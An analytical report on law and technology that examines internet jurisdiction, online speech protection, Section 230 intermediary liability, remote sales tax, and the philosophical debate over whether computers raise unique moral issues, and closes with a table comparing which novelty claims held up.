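In *Law And Borders* (1996), David Johnson and David Post turned the idea into a legal argument. They gave four reasons why law normally stops at borders. A government has power over the people and goods in its territory. Acts usually have their strongest effects nearby. The people who live in a place have the best claim to make its rules. And a border gives travelers notice that different rules apply beyond it.

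They argued that the internet had broken each of these links. Too many messages crossed national borders for officials to inspect, and a determined user could make his computer appear to be elsewhere. A website in Brazil affected Brazilians no more than one in Belgium or Belize did, so no nation had a special claim to regulate it. Users often could not tell where a site was, so they had no warning of whose law applied.

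Minnesota's attorney general had claimed authority over gambling on foreign websites because state residents could reach them. Johnson and Post also argued that, by the same reasoning, Singapore or Iraq could regulate American companies, and every website would be under every country's law at once.

Johnson and Post's remedy was to treat cyberspace as a separate place. They argued that people knew when they entered it, since they had to pass through a screen and usually a password. Governments, they said, should let users and system operators make the rules there, much as they let churches and stock exchanges govern their members. They made an exception for rules that seriously harmed "the vital interests of others who never visit this new space". This exception is broad, because a woman whom strangers defame on a message board, or a novelist whose book they copy, may never have visited the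 site.

In 1998 the law professor Jack Goldsmith replied to Johnson and Post in *Against Cyberanarchy* with the example of an imaginary Seattle firm that sells digital books. The firm sends *Lady Chatterley's Lover* to an anonymous customer without knowing that the customer lives in Singapore, where, in the example, the novel counts as criminal pornography. Johnson and Post would say that Singapore could not stop the sale, and that if it tried, the firm might withdraw the book everywhere.

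Goldsmith answered that such conflicts were ordinary. The Supreme Court had applied American antitrust law to London reinsurers whose conduct was legal in England, because the conduct affected American buyers. He also thought Johnson and Post had confused the laws a country can pass with those it can enforce. Tobago could legislate for the whole world, but it could generally punish only people who had property on the island, came there, or lived in a country willing to cooperate. Singapore could do little to the Seattle firm unless the firm had staff or money there.

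Singapore could still punish its own residents for buying the book or order local internet providers to block the site. Some buyers would get around the block, but Goldsmith wrote that "regulation need not be perfect to be effective". Users could choose which law governed their contracts with one another, as merchants do, but they could not agree to suspend criminal law or the rights of people outside the agreement.

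The same limits that protect an honest bookseller in Seattle also protect a swindler in a country that will not extradite him. The CompuServe case was also awkward for Goldsmith. In December 1995 Bavarian officials threatened to prosecute the American online service over sexual discussion groups. CompuServe could not block the groups for German customers alone, so it blocked them for customers worldwide. This was the spillover that Johnson and Post feared, but Goldsmith expected better filtering to solve the problem.

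### Seventy percent of French users

A French case soon tested that expectation. In 2000 two groups, the League Against Racism and Antisemitism and the French Union of Jewish Students, sued Yahoo because people in France could see Nazi objects for sale on its American auction site. Displaying them in France was a crime. In May Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez ordered Yahoo to make access from France impossible. Yahoo replied that no technology could do this, and Gomez appointed three experts: Ben Laurie, François Wallon and Vinton Cerf, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols.

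Each computer on the internet uses a numerical address, usually assigned by an access provider, and databases can match many of these addresses to a country. The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000) reproduces a calculation of how often this worked for people in France. The French providers' association found that about 80 percent of its members' connections used recognizably French addresses, and its members served 87 percent of people who connected from home. Multiplying the two gives a success rate of roughly 70 percent for home users. Most of the failures involved international companies such as AOL, whose French customers appeared to be in Virginia.

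Laurie and Wallon proposed asking users with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality, and thought the two methods together would identify nearly 90 percent. The order does not show how they reached that figure, which depended on people telling the truth. Cerf objected that users could lie, and that Yahoo would have to question people around the world to satisfy one French court. But he accepted the 70 percent estimate at the hearing.

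Gomez noticed that Yahoo already showed French advertisements to visitors from France, so it had a way to recognize them. It could also check where buyers wanted their purchases delivered, and it already refused to auction human organs, drugs and live animals. In November he gave the company three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs a day. Software that located users existed because advertisers would pay for it, which supports Lessig's view that the internet's apparent lack of borders was a matter of design, not a law of nature.

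Yahoo soon banned items associated with racist groups from its auctions altogether, and said the French orders had nothing to do with it. If the orders did prompt the ban, a French judge had changed what Americans could buy. Goldsmith, in *Yahoo! Brought To Earth*, dismissed the alarm over the case and compared the internet to the telephone and the post. The comparison shows why a country may punish harm that arrives from abroad, but it explains less about a web page that readers everywhere share, because the easiest way to obey one country may be to remove the page for all of them.

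Yahoo also asked American courts to declare the French orders unenforceable. It won before a federal judge in California, but Opinio Juris' *Ninth Circuit En Banc Dismisses Yahoo! Case* (2006) reports that the appeals court dismissed the case without deciding whether the orders were enforceable. Most of its judges thought they had jurisdiction over the French groups, but the others, joined by some who thought the dispute was not yet ripe for decision, had enough votes to dismiss it.

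### An article from New Jersey, a reader in Victoria

In October 2000 the American magazine *Barron's* published an article online that the Melbourne businessman Joseph Gutnick said defamed him. He sued the magazine's owner, Dow Jones, in Victoria, Australia, and only for the harm to his reputation there. Dow Jones argued that the internet was unlike any earlier medium, so a publisher should answer only to the law of the place where it kept its servers. Otherwise, it said, a publisher would have to consider the law of every country.

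In *Dow Jones & Company Inc v Gutnick* (2002), the High Court of Australia unanimously rejected Dow Jones's argument that an online article is published where its server is. Four of the judges wrote that a libel does no harm until somebody reads and understands it, so publication involves two people and may happen where the reader is. Newspapers, radio and satellite television had already crossed borders. The proposed rule was also less certain than it sounded. Dow Jones made an exception for servers whose location was "adventitious or opportunistic", and courts would have to decide whether that covered a company that chose a country for its low costs, or kept servers in two countries. Nor did a publisher have to check every law "from Afghanistan to Zimbabwe", because it would usually know where the person it was writing about had a reputation to lose.

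That reasoning suits a financial magazine writing about a man who lives in Melbourne better than it suits a blogger writing about a world-famous actor. The judges also left room for a new defense for publishers who had acted reasonably by the standards of their own country. In 2010 Congress added some protection by forbidding American courts to enforce foreign libel judgments that would violate the First Amendment. An American publisher with no property abroad can therefore ignore such a judgment as long as it stays in the United States, as Goldsmith's account of enforcement predicts.

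By 2006 Goldsmith thought the argument was over. *Who Controls the Internet?* (Goldsmith and Wu, 2006) tells the history of the idea that the internet would free people from government and borders, and of how governments defeated it. According to Movius (2007), its main argument is that governments keep control by coercing local intermediaries, the firms that carry or host what others say or sell. Orin Kerr counted nine case studies in the book, which together describe an internet that regulation had made increasingly "bordered". Mueller (2006), in *The New Cyber-Conservatism*, accused Goldsmith and Wu of "premature triumphalism".

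Later events have mostly supported Goldsmith and Wu. In August 2024 a Brazilian Supreme Court judge ordered internet providers to block the social network X, which had refused to remove certain accounts and had no legal representative in the country. He also froze money belonging to Starlink, another of Elon Musk's companies. X complied, and Brazilians regained access in October. Many had reached the site during the ban through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, as Johnson and Post had said determined users would.

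The claim that territorial law cannot govern the internet failed in law, and no country has recognized cyberspace as a separate jurisdiction. The claim was factually wrong about any company with staff, customers or money to lose in a country. It remains partly right about criminals who hide well or live under governments that protect them. It also fairly described what CompuServe could do in 1995, but Barlow, Johnson and Post treated that temporary limit as permanent.

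Ordinary law did need some adjustment. Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, considers the internet's cheap long-distance connections largely a change of degree, since people could already talk by mail and telephone. Those connections still made courts rethink when a state could summon an out-of-state defendant. In 1997 a federal court in Pennsylvania allowed suits against websites that did business with the state's residents, but not against those that only displayed information. Some, but not all, other courts adopted this test.

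### Was the internet like broadcasting?

The Communications Decency Act, part of the 1996 telecommunications law, provoked Barlow. It set a penalty of up to two years in prison for knowingly sending an indecent message to a minor, or displaying "patently offensive" sexual material where minors could see it. Barlow complained that Congress had banned online the seven words that broadcasters could not use.

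Government lawyers relied on the Supreme Court's ruling about George Carlin's radio monologue. They made a continuity argument by comparing the internet to radio, but the law treated radio as an exception because of earlier novelty arguments.

In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) the Supreme Court refused to extend the broadcast exception to the internet. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the exception rested on a long history of government supervision, the shortage of frequencies, and the way broadcasts enter the home uninvited. The internet had no such history, and it was hardly scarce, since some 40 million people used it and anyone with a phone line could become a "town crier". Users rarely came across sexual pages by accident, because reaching them took several deliberate steps. The Court therefore gave online speech full First Amendment protection, like print. The Act failed because it suppressed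 a great deal that adults had a right to say to one another.

Lessig's *What Things Regulate Speech* (1998) attributes the challengers' victory to their persuading the justices that less burdensome ways existed to keep children from pornography, such as filtering software. Congress would have to wait and see what developed. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who dissented in part, regarded the Act as an attempt to create adult zones like those in a city. She thought it failed because most websites in 1997 could not tell adults from children, and wrote that the Court had to judge the law by the internet as it then existed.

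The justices' finding that the internet is not scarce has lasted, but their finding about age checks no longer held by the time of *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Court upheld the Texas law on pornographic websites under intermediate scrutiny. The law covers sites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. Visitors must prove their age with government identification or transaction records, and a site that does not check may owe $10,000 a day.

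Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for six justices, reasoned that states had long been free to keep such material from children, and that this power included asking for proof of age. He compared 1999, when two in five American households had internet access, mostly through a desktop computer, with 2024, when 95 percent of teenagers had access to a smartphone. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, thought the law had to face strict scrutiny because it burdened adults based on what they wanted to see, though she thought it might survive. She pointed out that showing identification to a website differs from showing it to a shop clerk because the visitor cannot know what the site will do with the information. Lessig had made the same observation about online shops that invisibly track their customers.

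Pornhub's owner had already responded to the Texas law in 2024 by blocking visitors from the state, which it found easier than asking for proof of age. In 2000, Yahoo had told a French court that identifying visitors by location was not feasible.

The claim that online speech should get only the protection given to broadcasting failed in 1997 and has not succeeded since. Justice Thomas relied on an old rule about selling sexual material to minors, which also applies to magazines, rather than on scarcity. The internet was never short of room for speakers. Justice Stevens's remark that users seldom meet unwanted material by accident is less accurate now, because apps choose videos and play them without waiting for a request. That may be a reason to protect children, but it would not justify officials supervising the political balance of what people post.

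### Who answers for a user's post?

Under the older law of libel, a newspaper that prints a reader's letter is as responsible for it as the writer, but a bookseller is not responsible for a defamatory book if he neither knew nor had reason to suspect that it was defamatory. English judges developed this defense in the nineteenth century for newspaper sellers and circulating libraries, as the High Court of Australia noted. In 1959 the US Supreme Court gave booksellers constitutional protection in obscenity cases, reasoning that booksellers who were liable for books they hadn't read would sell only the few they had time to inspect.

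*Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991) applied the bookseller's rule to an online service. A CompuServe contractor published a daily newsletter about journalists, and a competitor alleged that it had printed lies about him. CompuServe had no chance to read the newsletter before it appeared. A federal judge in New York compared the service to a library and dismissed the claim because there was no evidence that CompuServe knew or should have known of the statements.

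CompuServe's rival Prodigy advertised itself as a service for families. It published rules of conduct, used software to catch obscene words, and appointed volunteers to remove offensive messages. In October 1994 an anonymous user of its financial board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont and its president, Daniel Porush, of fraud. The firm sued Prodigy for $200 million. In May 1995 a New York trial judge ruled in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* that a company that controlled what appeared on its boards was a publisher, like a newspaper. Porush later pleaded guilty to securities fraud, so the accusation may well have been true.

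Under the two rulings, a company that read nothing was treated as a bookseller, while one that tried to remove obscenity became responsible for every libel it missed. Prodigy received about 60,000 messages a day and could not check them all. The safest course was to stop moderating, but Congress was worried about online pornography and wanted the opposite.

Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote a bill to reverse the Prodigy ruling. The House approved it by 420 votes to 4, and it became Section 230 of the Communications Act as part of the same 1996 law that contained the indecency ban. Its two main provisions bar anyone from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided, and protect a service that removes objectionable material in good faith. Federal criminal law and intellectual property law still apply.

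*Zeran v. America Online* (1997) settled a question the 1996 text had left open: whether a service could still be liable, as a bookseller would be, after someone told it about a libel. In April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts with jokes about the victims and told buyers to call "Ken" at Kenneth Zeran's number in Seattle. Zeran knew nothing about the advertisement. He got death threats and, within days, an abusive call about every two minutes, on a line he needed for his business. AOL removed the advertisement, but others took its place.

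Zeran sued AOL for acting too slowly. The federal appeals court for Virginia and neighboring states ruled against him, reasoning that a distributor is a kind of publisher, so Section 230 protected AOL even after he had complained. Judge Harvie Wilkinson feared that if a complaint could make a company liable, anyone who disliked a message could get it removed by calling it libelous, because a company with millions of messages would find it cheaper to delete than to investigate. Zeran never found out who had placed the advertisements, so he had nobody else to sue over them.

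Most courts followed the ruling in Zeran's case, but in narrower fields Congress has used the notice rule that Wilkinson rejected. Since 1998, hosts have generally had to remove material promptly after a complaint to keep their protection against copyright claims. A 2025 statute requires platforms to remove sexual images published without the consent of the person shown within 48 hours of a valid request. Part of Wilkinson's fear has come true under the copyright system, where people have used false complaints to silence critics, but the system has not driven hosts out of business.

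### Suing over the design

Since about 2020 plaintiffs have made more progress suing over how platforms work than over what users post. In 2017 two teenagers and a 20-year-old man died in Wisconsin when their car hit a tree at more than 100 miles an hour. Shortly before, one of them had opened a Snapchat feature that displayed the user's speed on a photo. The parents of two of them sued, arguing that the feature encouraged reckless driving. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) a federal appeals court in California let the case proceed because the duty to design a safe product was separate from publishing anyone's message.

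The distinction is not always clear. In 2019 an appeals court in New York rejected a claim against the dating app Grindr by Matthew Herrick, whose former boyfriend had used fake profiles to send more than a thousand men to his home and workplace. Herrick also complained of unsafe design, but his harm came from what another user had written. In August 2024 the Third Circuit allowed a mother to sue TikTok after her ten-year-old daughter died imitating a video the app had recommended. The judges relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, which had given platforms First Amendment rights over how they arrange users' posts, and reasoned that a recommendation is TikTok's own speech.

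Thousands of families and school districts have sued social media companies over features such as endless scrolling and automatic playback. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child, and awarded her $6 million. The companies argued that the posts, not the features, held her attention. Posts do matter, but a feature can make the same posts much harder to stop viewing, and the company alone decides whether to include it.

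The claim that intermediaries needed their own rule has held up in law better than any other claim about the early internet. Section 230 remains in force after thirty years, and Congress has made only one substantial exception, for sex trafficking, in 2018. Members of both parties have introduced bills to repeal Section 230. The law covers only information that someone else provides, so it may not protect a company whose own chatbot writes the harmful words.

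The facts supported a rule, but a narrower one than the rule that resulted. The perverse incentive was real, although it came from a single trial judge. In 1999 New York's highest court decided, without relying on Section 230, that Prodigy was not the publisher of an impostor's messages, so judges might eventually have removed the incentive one state at a time. The flood of messages was a reason not to hold Prodigy responsible for what it had not read, but a much weaker reason to protect AOL from a man who had already called to complain. Companies also do more now than the message boards of 1996 did, because they select posts for each user and have software that can check nearly all of them.

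### Sales tax without a shop

The argument about sales tax began with paper catalogs. A customer who buys from an out-of-state seller usually owes his own state a "use tax" equal to its sales tax, but hardly anyone pays it, so states want the seller to collect it. In 1967 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not make a company collect the tax if its only contact with customers there was by mail or common carrier.

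The Court reconsidered in *Quill Corp. v. North Dakota* (1992). Quill sold nearly $1 million of office supplies a year by catalog and telephone to about 3,000 customers in North Dakota, but had no premises or staff there. The justices kept the rule that a seller needed a physical presence in the state, partly because companies had relied on it for 25 years. They were also concerned about the burden on interstate trade, since more than 6,000 places in the country could levy such taxes. Congress could have changed the rule but did not.

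Online shops inherited this protection. Sellers made the continuity argument, that a website was another form of catalog, while the states argued that the internet had changed the facts. In 2016, South Dakota passed a law to challenge the rule. It required sellers to collect tax if they had more than $100,000 in sales or at least 200 separate transactions in the state in a year. The state then sued the furniture retailer Wayfair and two other online companies.

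In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018) the Court overruled *Quill* by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy cited the growth of remote sales, from about $180 billion in mail-order sales in 1992 to an estimated $453.5 billion in online retail sales alone in 2017. Fewer than 2 percent of Americans had internet access in 1992, and about 89 percent had it by 2018. Estimates of the tax that states lost ranged from $8 billion to $33 billion a year, and South Dakota put its own loss at $48 million to $58 million.

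Kennedy also argued that physical presence had never measured the burden of compliance. A firm with one salesperson in every state had to collect tax everywhere, while a firm with 500 salespeople in one building and a national website did not. South Dakota had reduced the burden by exempting small sellers, not taxing past sales, offering sellers free software, and joining more than twenty states in an agreement to simplify their taxes.

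Chief Justice John Roberts, in dissent, agreed that the old rule had been wrong but wanted Congress to change it. More than 10,000 jurisdictions levied sales taxes, some with very fine distinctions. Illinois, for example, taxed Snickers as candy but treated Twix as food because it contains flour. Roberts added that states were already collecting most of what remote sellers owed, since the largest companies had begun to pay. His figures cast doubt on the highest estimates of lost revenue, but they are no reason to make a local shop collect a tax that its online competitor could ignore.

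By January 2023, every state with a general sales tax required remote sellers to collect it. That year South Dakota dropped its 200-transaction threshold for requiring collection. Under that threshold, a seller with $1,000 in annual sales of five-dollar stickers could have had to collect the tax, even though the paperwork would have cost more than the tax was worth.

From 1967 to 2018, states could not legally make remote sellers collect tax. The reason for this rule was partly right, since keeping track of thousands of tax rules was hard in 1992 and still is for a small seller. But the difficulty depended on a seller's size and software, while the Court had tied the rule to the location of the seller's buildings. States have since dealt with much of the remaining problem by requiring marketplaces such as Amazon and eBay to collect the tax for the small merchants who sell through them.

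## Whether computers raised new moral questions, 1985 to 2003

While courts decided which old laws applied to code and websites, philosophers debated whether computers had created moral problems that nobody had faced before. If they had, universities needed a separate subject called computer ethics, and perhaps new moral principles to teach in it; otherwise, ordinary ethics courses could cover the problems.

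The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics* (2001) traces the debate to Old Dominion University in Virginia. In 1976 Walter Maner, who taught medical ethics there, noticed that cases often became harder when they involved computers, and he thought some of the resulting problems were entirely new. His colleague Deborah Johnson doubted it, and the two began discussing cases.

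### Policy vacuums

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, gave the most influential account of why computers cause moral trouble in *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985). He observed that computers let people do new things, so people face choices for which they have no rules or only rules that fit badly. He called this a policy vacuum. Often there is a conceptual vacuum as well, because nobody has decided what kind of thing the rule is about. Before lawmakers can protect a computer program, for instance, they must decide whether it is an expression like a book, a process like an invention, or an idea that nobody can own. The American judges who disagreed about software copyright around 1980 were in this position. But stealing an office computer creates no vacuum, because the law of theft already covers it.

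Moor thought computers would keep producing policy vacuums because they are "logically malleable", meaning they can do anything that someone can describe as inputs, outputs and logical steps between them. Improving a can opener, by contrast, doesn't give it new kinds of tasks.

In the 1984 presidential election, American television networks used computers to project the winner while people in more than half the states were still voting. Moor thought this changed the question from how efficiently computers count votes to "What is a fair election?" He was right that there was a policy vacuum, and in 1985 the networks promised Congress not to project a state's result before its polls closed. But the moral question was older than computers. Until 1845 the states chose presidential electors on different days, so late voters could learn how earlier states had voted.

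Moor also argued that computers hide how they work, including the choices programmers make. American Airlines promoted a reservation system that sometimes suggested an American flight when a better one was available. Braniff, a bankrupt competitor, sued. Federal regulators banned biased displays in 1984 with a special rule for reservation systems, though pretending to give neutral advice while selling one's own goods was already a familiar wrong.

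Moor expected general ethics to supply the standards for judging a policy and did not ask for new moral principles. He also remarked that ethical disputes often depend on facts rather than values.

### New species of old problems

Johnson's textbook *Computer Ethics*, also published in 1985, described the field's problems as old ones "given a new twist" by computers. *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, an excerpt from the 2001 edition, compared them to new species of a familiar genus, because they always involve ideas such as privacy, harm and responsibility but have some new feature that makes the usual rules hard to apply.

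Johnson also rejected the view that people need only extend existing rules to computers. E-mail resembles a postcard, a telephone call and a sealed letter, and each comparison implies a different degree of privacy. In 1986 Congress gave weaker protection to e-mail that a provider had stored for more than 180 days. In 2010, 24 years later, a federal appeals court held that the police need a warrant to read such messages, reasoning that e-mail is like letters and calls. Johnson thought that choosing a comparison often settles a moral question without anyone noticing. She added that people who always copy old rules assume those rules were ideal.

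Johnson attributed the "new twist" to what she called the instrumentation of action, the physical means by which people do things. A customer who buys something from a computerized business also creates a lasting record, which the business can combine with other records into a profile. A person alone in a room can harm thousands of strangers by pressing a few keys. Moral rules had rested on the assumption that purchases left few traces and a few finger movements did little damage.

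To show that the underlying kinds of moral problem stay the same, she imagined visitors from outer space who sometimes behave strangely. People could call the behavior immoral only if it resembled something they already condemned, such as killing or lying. The example shows that a new moral problem must connect with some existing moral idea, but it is weak evidence that the kinds of problem stay the same, because ideas such as "harm" are so broad that hardly any problem could fall outside them. Friedman's example of courts that always do whatever is best for the child shows the same difficulty, since a principle that broad covers every new case.

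### Testing Maner's examples

Maner gave his fullest defense in a 1995 conference lecture. In *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology*, Maner (1996) called a problem unique if it essentially involves computers, exploits a property that only computers have, and would not have arisen without them. He counted a problem as unique when he could find no comparable case, involving some other machine, from which people could carry over their moral judgments. He gave eight examples, each based on a different property of computers.

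One of Maner's examples concerned the fixed space in which a computer stores a number. On September 19, 1989, a hospital computer system in Washington failed because it counted the days since January 1, 1900 in a space that could hold no number above 32,767, and the count had reached 32,768. A car's odometer also runs out of digits, Maner noted, but the car keeps running. He wrote that no other kind of machine had failed as catastrophically in a similar way. The space shuttle *Challenger* had done so in January 1986, when a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather and the shuttle broke apart, killing seven people. Engineers had warned about the seals the night before. Anyone who blames the managers for launching can apply the same judgment to people who let a hospital depend on a counter with a known limit.

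Maner also pointed out that computers make each calculation almost free. A thief who takes half a cent a month from each of 100,000 bank accounts collects $6,000 a year, while each customer loses six cents. Maner called this a kind of stealing that takes nothing of significant value. He argued that a heating-oil dealer who kept back one cup from every delivery, by comparison, would probably have costs greater than his gains.

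Moor had discussed nearly the same trick, in which a programmer diverted fractions of a cent left over from rounding, and called it "an ordinary case of stealing". He thought the novelty lay in how hard it was to detect. Moor was right. For centuries, criminals shaved slivers of silver from coins and spent the coins at face value, so that each owner lost almost nothing. England treated this as treason. Maner's method would exclude the comparison because coin clipping does not involve a machine, but people's moral judgments about clipping transfer easily to the programmer's theft.

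Maner rejected a Brown University official's claim that software piracy is ethically the same as shoplifting, because a person who copies a program gets a perfect version while the owner keeps the original. He was right, but the problem is older than computers. In 1769, judges debated whether Robert Taylor had wronged Andrew Millar by reprinting *The Seasons*, even though Taylor had taken none of Millar's copies. Computers let everyone make cheap, perfect copies, which is a strong reason for new rules but does not require a new moral idea.

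Maner's most original example concerns a man, paralyzed since birth, who wanted to keep sports statistics on a computer. Maner thought society had a duty to make computers accessible, but no such duty for bicycles, because programmers can adapt a computer to a head pointer, a breath-operated tube or a voice. The duty is new, but it follows from the ordinary principle that people should help more when helping is easy.

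Maner also allowed that a problem might be unique if it would have arisen in a very different form without computers. Johnson could accept this weaker claim. But Maner went further, concluding that a lack of good analogies "forces us to discover new moral values".

### Did printing produce Kant and Bentham?

Maner ended with a puzzle from the computer scientist Donald Gotterbarn, who asked why there should be computer ethics when the printing press transformed the spread of culture and nobody studies "Printing-press Ethics".

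Krystyna Górniak-Kocikowska, who spoke at the same conference, thought printing had led to new ethical theories. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computer Ethics*, she wrote that the theories of Jeremy Bentham and Immanuel Kant "were developed in response to the printing press revolution". Bentham judged actions by the happiness they produce, and Kant by whether everyone could act on the same principle. She predicted that computers would also lead to a new theory, and that it would be global, because rules for computer users work only if the vast majority of users respect them.

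Printing is a weak precedent. Kant published his main work on moral principles in 1785 and Bentham his in 1789, more than three centuries after Gutenberg. Print helped both men learn from earlier writers and reach readers, but it did the same for their opponents. Their central ideas also predate European printing. In ancient China, Mozi judged policies by their benefit to everyone, and the Stoics of Greece and Rome thought moral duties extended to all human beings.

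In a 1785 essay on the unauthorized reprinting of books, a moral problem that printing had caused, Kant argued that a publisher speaks to the public on the author's behalf, so a pirate wrongs the author by speaking for him without permission. Kant first decided what kind of thing a book is and then applied a familiar rule, which is the continuity argument that Johnson would later recommend.

Górniak-Kocikowska's claim that rules need nearly universal respect also fails because, as Goldsmith argued in the dispute over borders, a government can usefully punish those within its reach. Ten years later she wrote that she was happy not to have been wrong about the global character of computer ethics. The problems have become global, but no new theory has won acceptance around the world. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Terrell Bynum writes that she "may well be right" and cites new theories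 by Luciano Floridi and himself. Those theories show that computing has inspired philosophers, but she predicted a theory that people everywhere would accept.

### From unique machines to unique moral issues

In 2002 the philosopher Herman Tavani identified a mistake in many arguments that computers raise unique moral issues. The arguments started from two premises, that computers have unique technological features and that they raise moral issues, and concluded that some of those issues must be unique. Lecture notes from WelTec, a New Zealand college, summarize the point as the need to distinguish issues unique to a technology from unique ethical issues. A rifle can kill from farther away than any sword or bow, but shooting an innocent person from that distance is murder, just as stabbing him would be.

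Maner takes this step in his abstract for *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, a revised version of his lecture, where he explains that some issues are unique because they "inherit the unique properties of the technology". The original lecture is less open to Tavani's criticism, because Maner meant the search for analogies to show that the moral question had changed along with the machine. Its weakness is that a failure to find an analogy may only mean that nobody has thought of one yet.

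Tavani discussed the case of Amy Boyer, whom a stalker, Liam Youens, shot dead in New Hampshire in 1999. Youens had written about her on a website and bought information about her from an online firm, Docusearch. Stalking is an old crime, but the internet let him find and buy information easily without leaving home. Docusearch obtained one crucial fact, where she worked, by having someone telephone her under a false pretext. In 2003 the New Hampshire Supreme Court held that a firm selling personal information about someone must take reasonable care not to expose that person to foreseeable harm. The court relied on the ordinary law of negligence, but it had to decide for the first time that the duty covered such firms.

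Kenneth Himma examined whether computer ethics must be unique to count as a separate discipline in *The relationship between the uniqueness of computer ethics and its independence* (2003). Himma (2007), in *Foundational issues in information ethics*, distinguished four claims that people might be making:

- The meta-ethical thesis holds that traditional concepts such as "obligatory", "permissible" and "good" cannot adequately describe some acts involving computers.
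- The normative thesis holds that existing moral theories do not contain the answer to some problems, so even a perfectly intelligent person could not find it there.
- The epistemological thesis holds that the theories may contain the answer, but people cannot work it out because their usual analogies fail.
- The property thesis holds that computers have moral properties that no other nonliving artifact has. One might argue, for example, that a computer could be a person in the moral sense.

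Himma quickly rejected the meta-ethical thesis because he saw little reason to think the existing categories were insufficient. He attributed the epistemological thesis to Maner, but that thesis does not support Maner's conclusion. If analogies fail, people need better ways of applying their principles, but Maner inferred that they needed new principles, which only the normative thesis would justify.

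### Five positions on a new ethics

Floridi and Sanders (2002), in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, sorted the field into five positions. According to the most pessimistic, which they called the "no resolution approach", computer ethics has no foundation and its dilemmas have no solution. Its supporters relied on Donn Parker, who in 1977 asked professionals to judge 47 invented cases and found that they still disagreed after long discussion. In one, a police clerk gave a company the arrest records of its new employees as a favor, and nine of the 33 judges saw no ethical issue. Floridi and Sanders replied that inconsistent answers do not prove that a question has no answer, just as a survey of rival cricket fans does not prove that neither team will win.

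Gotterbarn treated computer ethics as a set of professional standards for people who build computer systems. Floridi and Sanders considered this approach useful for teaching but too narrow, since questions about privacy affect everyone. They called Maner's position radical and objected that none of his examples was uncontroversially unique, and that even a unique problem would not automatically need its own discipline. They called Johnson's position conservative and objected that it does not indicate which moral theory to apply. They also found its image of a new species inconclusive, because a new species may differ slightly or enormously from its ancestors.

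Their own "innovative" position was that computing had shown that existing theories were limited and that an additional one was needed, which they called information ethics. In this theory, everything that exists is an information object with some minimal claim to respect, which other considerations can override. They called damage to such objects "entropy" and considered it a form of evil. On this view, an action can be wrong because it impoverishes the world's information, even if no living thing suffers.

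Floridi and Sanders admitted that the theory is not immediately useful for solving particular problems. The theory also follows from a general view about existence, so if it is true, it was true before anyone built a computer. To show that computing made it necessary, they needed a case that the older theories could not handle, and their article does not give one.

### What the debate settled

By 2003 philosophers had shown that computer ethics did not have to be unique to deserve study. Floridi and Sanders gave a simpler reason to study it, which was that the field requires specialized knowledge. Medical ethics is a field for the same reason, although questions about consent and death also arise outside medicine. Johnson and Maner both accepted Moor's central claim that computers create policy vacuums, and lawmakers have filled many of them. The claim that computers require new moral principles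 did not win general agreement, because critics could usually find an older case that raised the same question.

The participants disagreed about how different a case must be to count as new, and about whether the answers existing theories give are good ones. Johnson expected computer ethics to disappear into ordinary ethics once computers were everywhere. That has not happened, and *The History of Digital Ethics* (Müller, 2022) describes the field, now called digital ethics, as lively.

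Himma's property thesis remained open for a different reason. It concerns whether a machine could itself have moral standing, which depends on what the machine is like, so examples of human misconduct could not decide it. The other claims concern what people do with computers, and philosophers could test them against theft, copying and stalking.

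## Which features went with claims that held up

The philosophers who debated computer ethics tested each supposed novelty by looking for an older case like it. The legal claims about printing, radio, encryption and the early internet can also be tested by their outcomes, because most of them have had time to succeed or fail. The table lists two verdicts for each of ten such claims, one in law and one on the facts, followed by answers to the six questions introduced at the start. The coding is this report's own, and a careful reader could dispute several cells. A dash means the question does not apply.

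| Claim | Held up in law? | Held up on the facts? | 1. Did a fact behind the old rule change? | 2. Did the change last? | 3. Had the old rule been tried, and failed? | 4. Was anyone within reach? | 5. One rule or a new order? | 6. Who stood to gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print needs a license before publication | No, ended in England in 1695 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Usually | New order | Church, Crown, printers' guild |
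| Print needs a right to copy | Yes, since 1710 | Yes, for a short right | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | One rule | Booksellers, authors |
| Government must assign exclusive frequencies | Yes, since 1927 | Half | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | New order | Established stations, politicians |
| Scarcity lets officials supervise programs | Partly | No longer | Partly | No | No | Yes | New order | Officials, people denied airtime |
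| Function removes code from speech | Only narrowly, since 2026 | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Broad exemption from speech law | Intelligence agencies |
| All code is protected speech | No | No | No | – | No | Yes | Broad exemption from regulation | Publishers of code |
| The net lies beyond territorial law | No | Mostly not | Yes | No | No | Usually | New order | Users, online firms |
| Online speech gets only broadcasting's protection | No | No | No | – | No | Sometimes | Broad exception to speech law | Officials, worried parents |
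| Intermediaries need their own rule | Yes, since 1996 | Yes, for a narrower rule | Yes | Partly | Yes | Often not | One rule | Platforms |
| States cannot make remote sellers collect tax | No, ended in 2018 | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | One rule | Remote sellers |

Advocates of three of these claims argued from continuity, saying that a program is a piece of writing, that the internet is like radio, and that a website is like a mail-order catalog. The table includes these claims because each would have given a new technology unusual treatment, even if that treatment came from an older technology.

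### What separated the survivors

Three claims held up in law with little qualification: the right to copy, exclusive frequencies, and the special rule for intermediaries. They differ most clearly from the others in that the old rules had already been tried and had failed, for Venetian printers, American radio listeners and Prodigy respectively. By contrast, Barlow declared cyberspace independent before most governments had tried to govern it, and American officials restricted encryption programs because of harm they expected.

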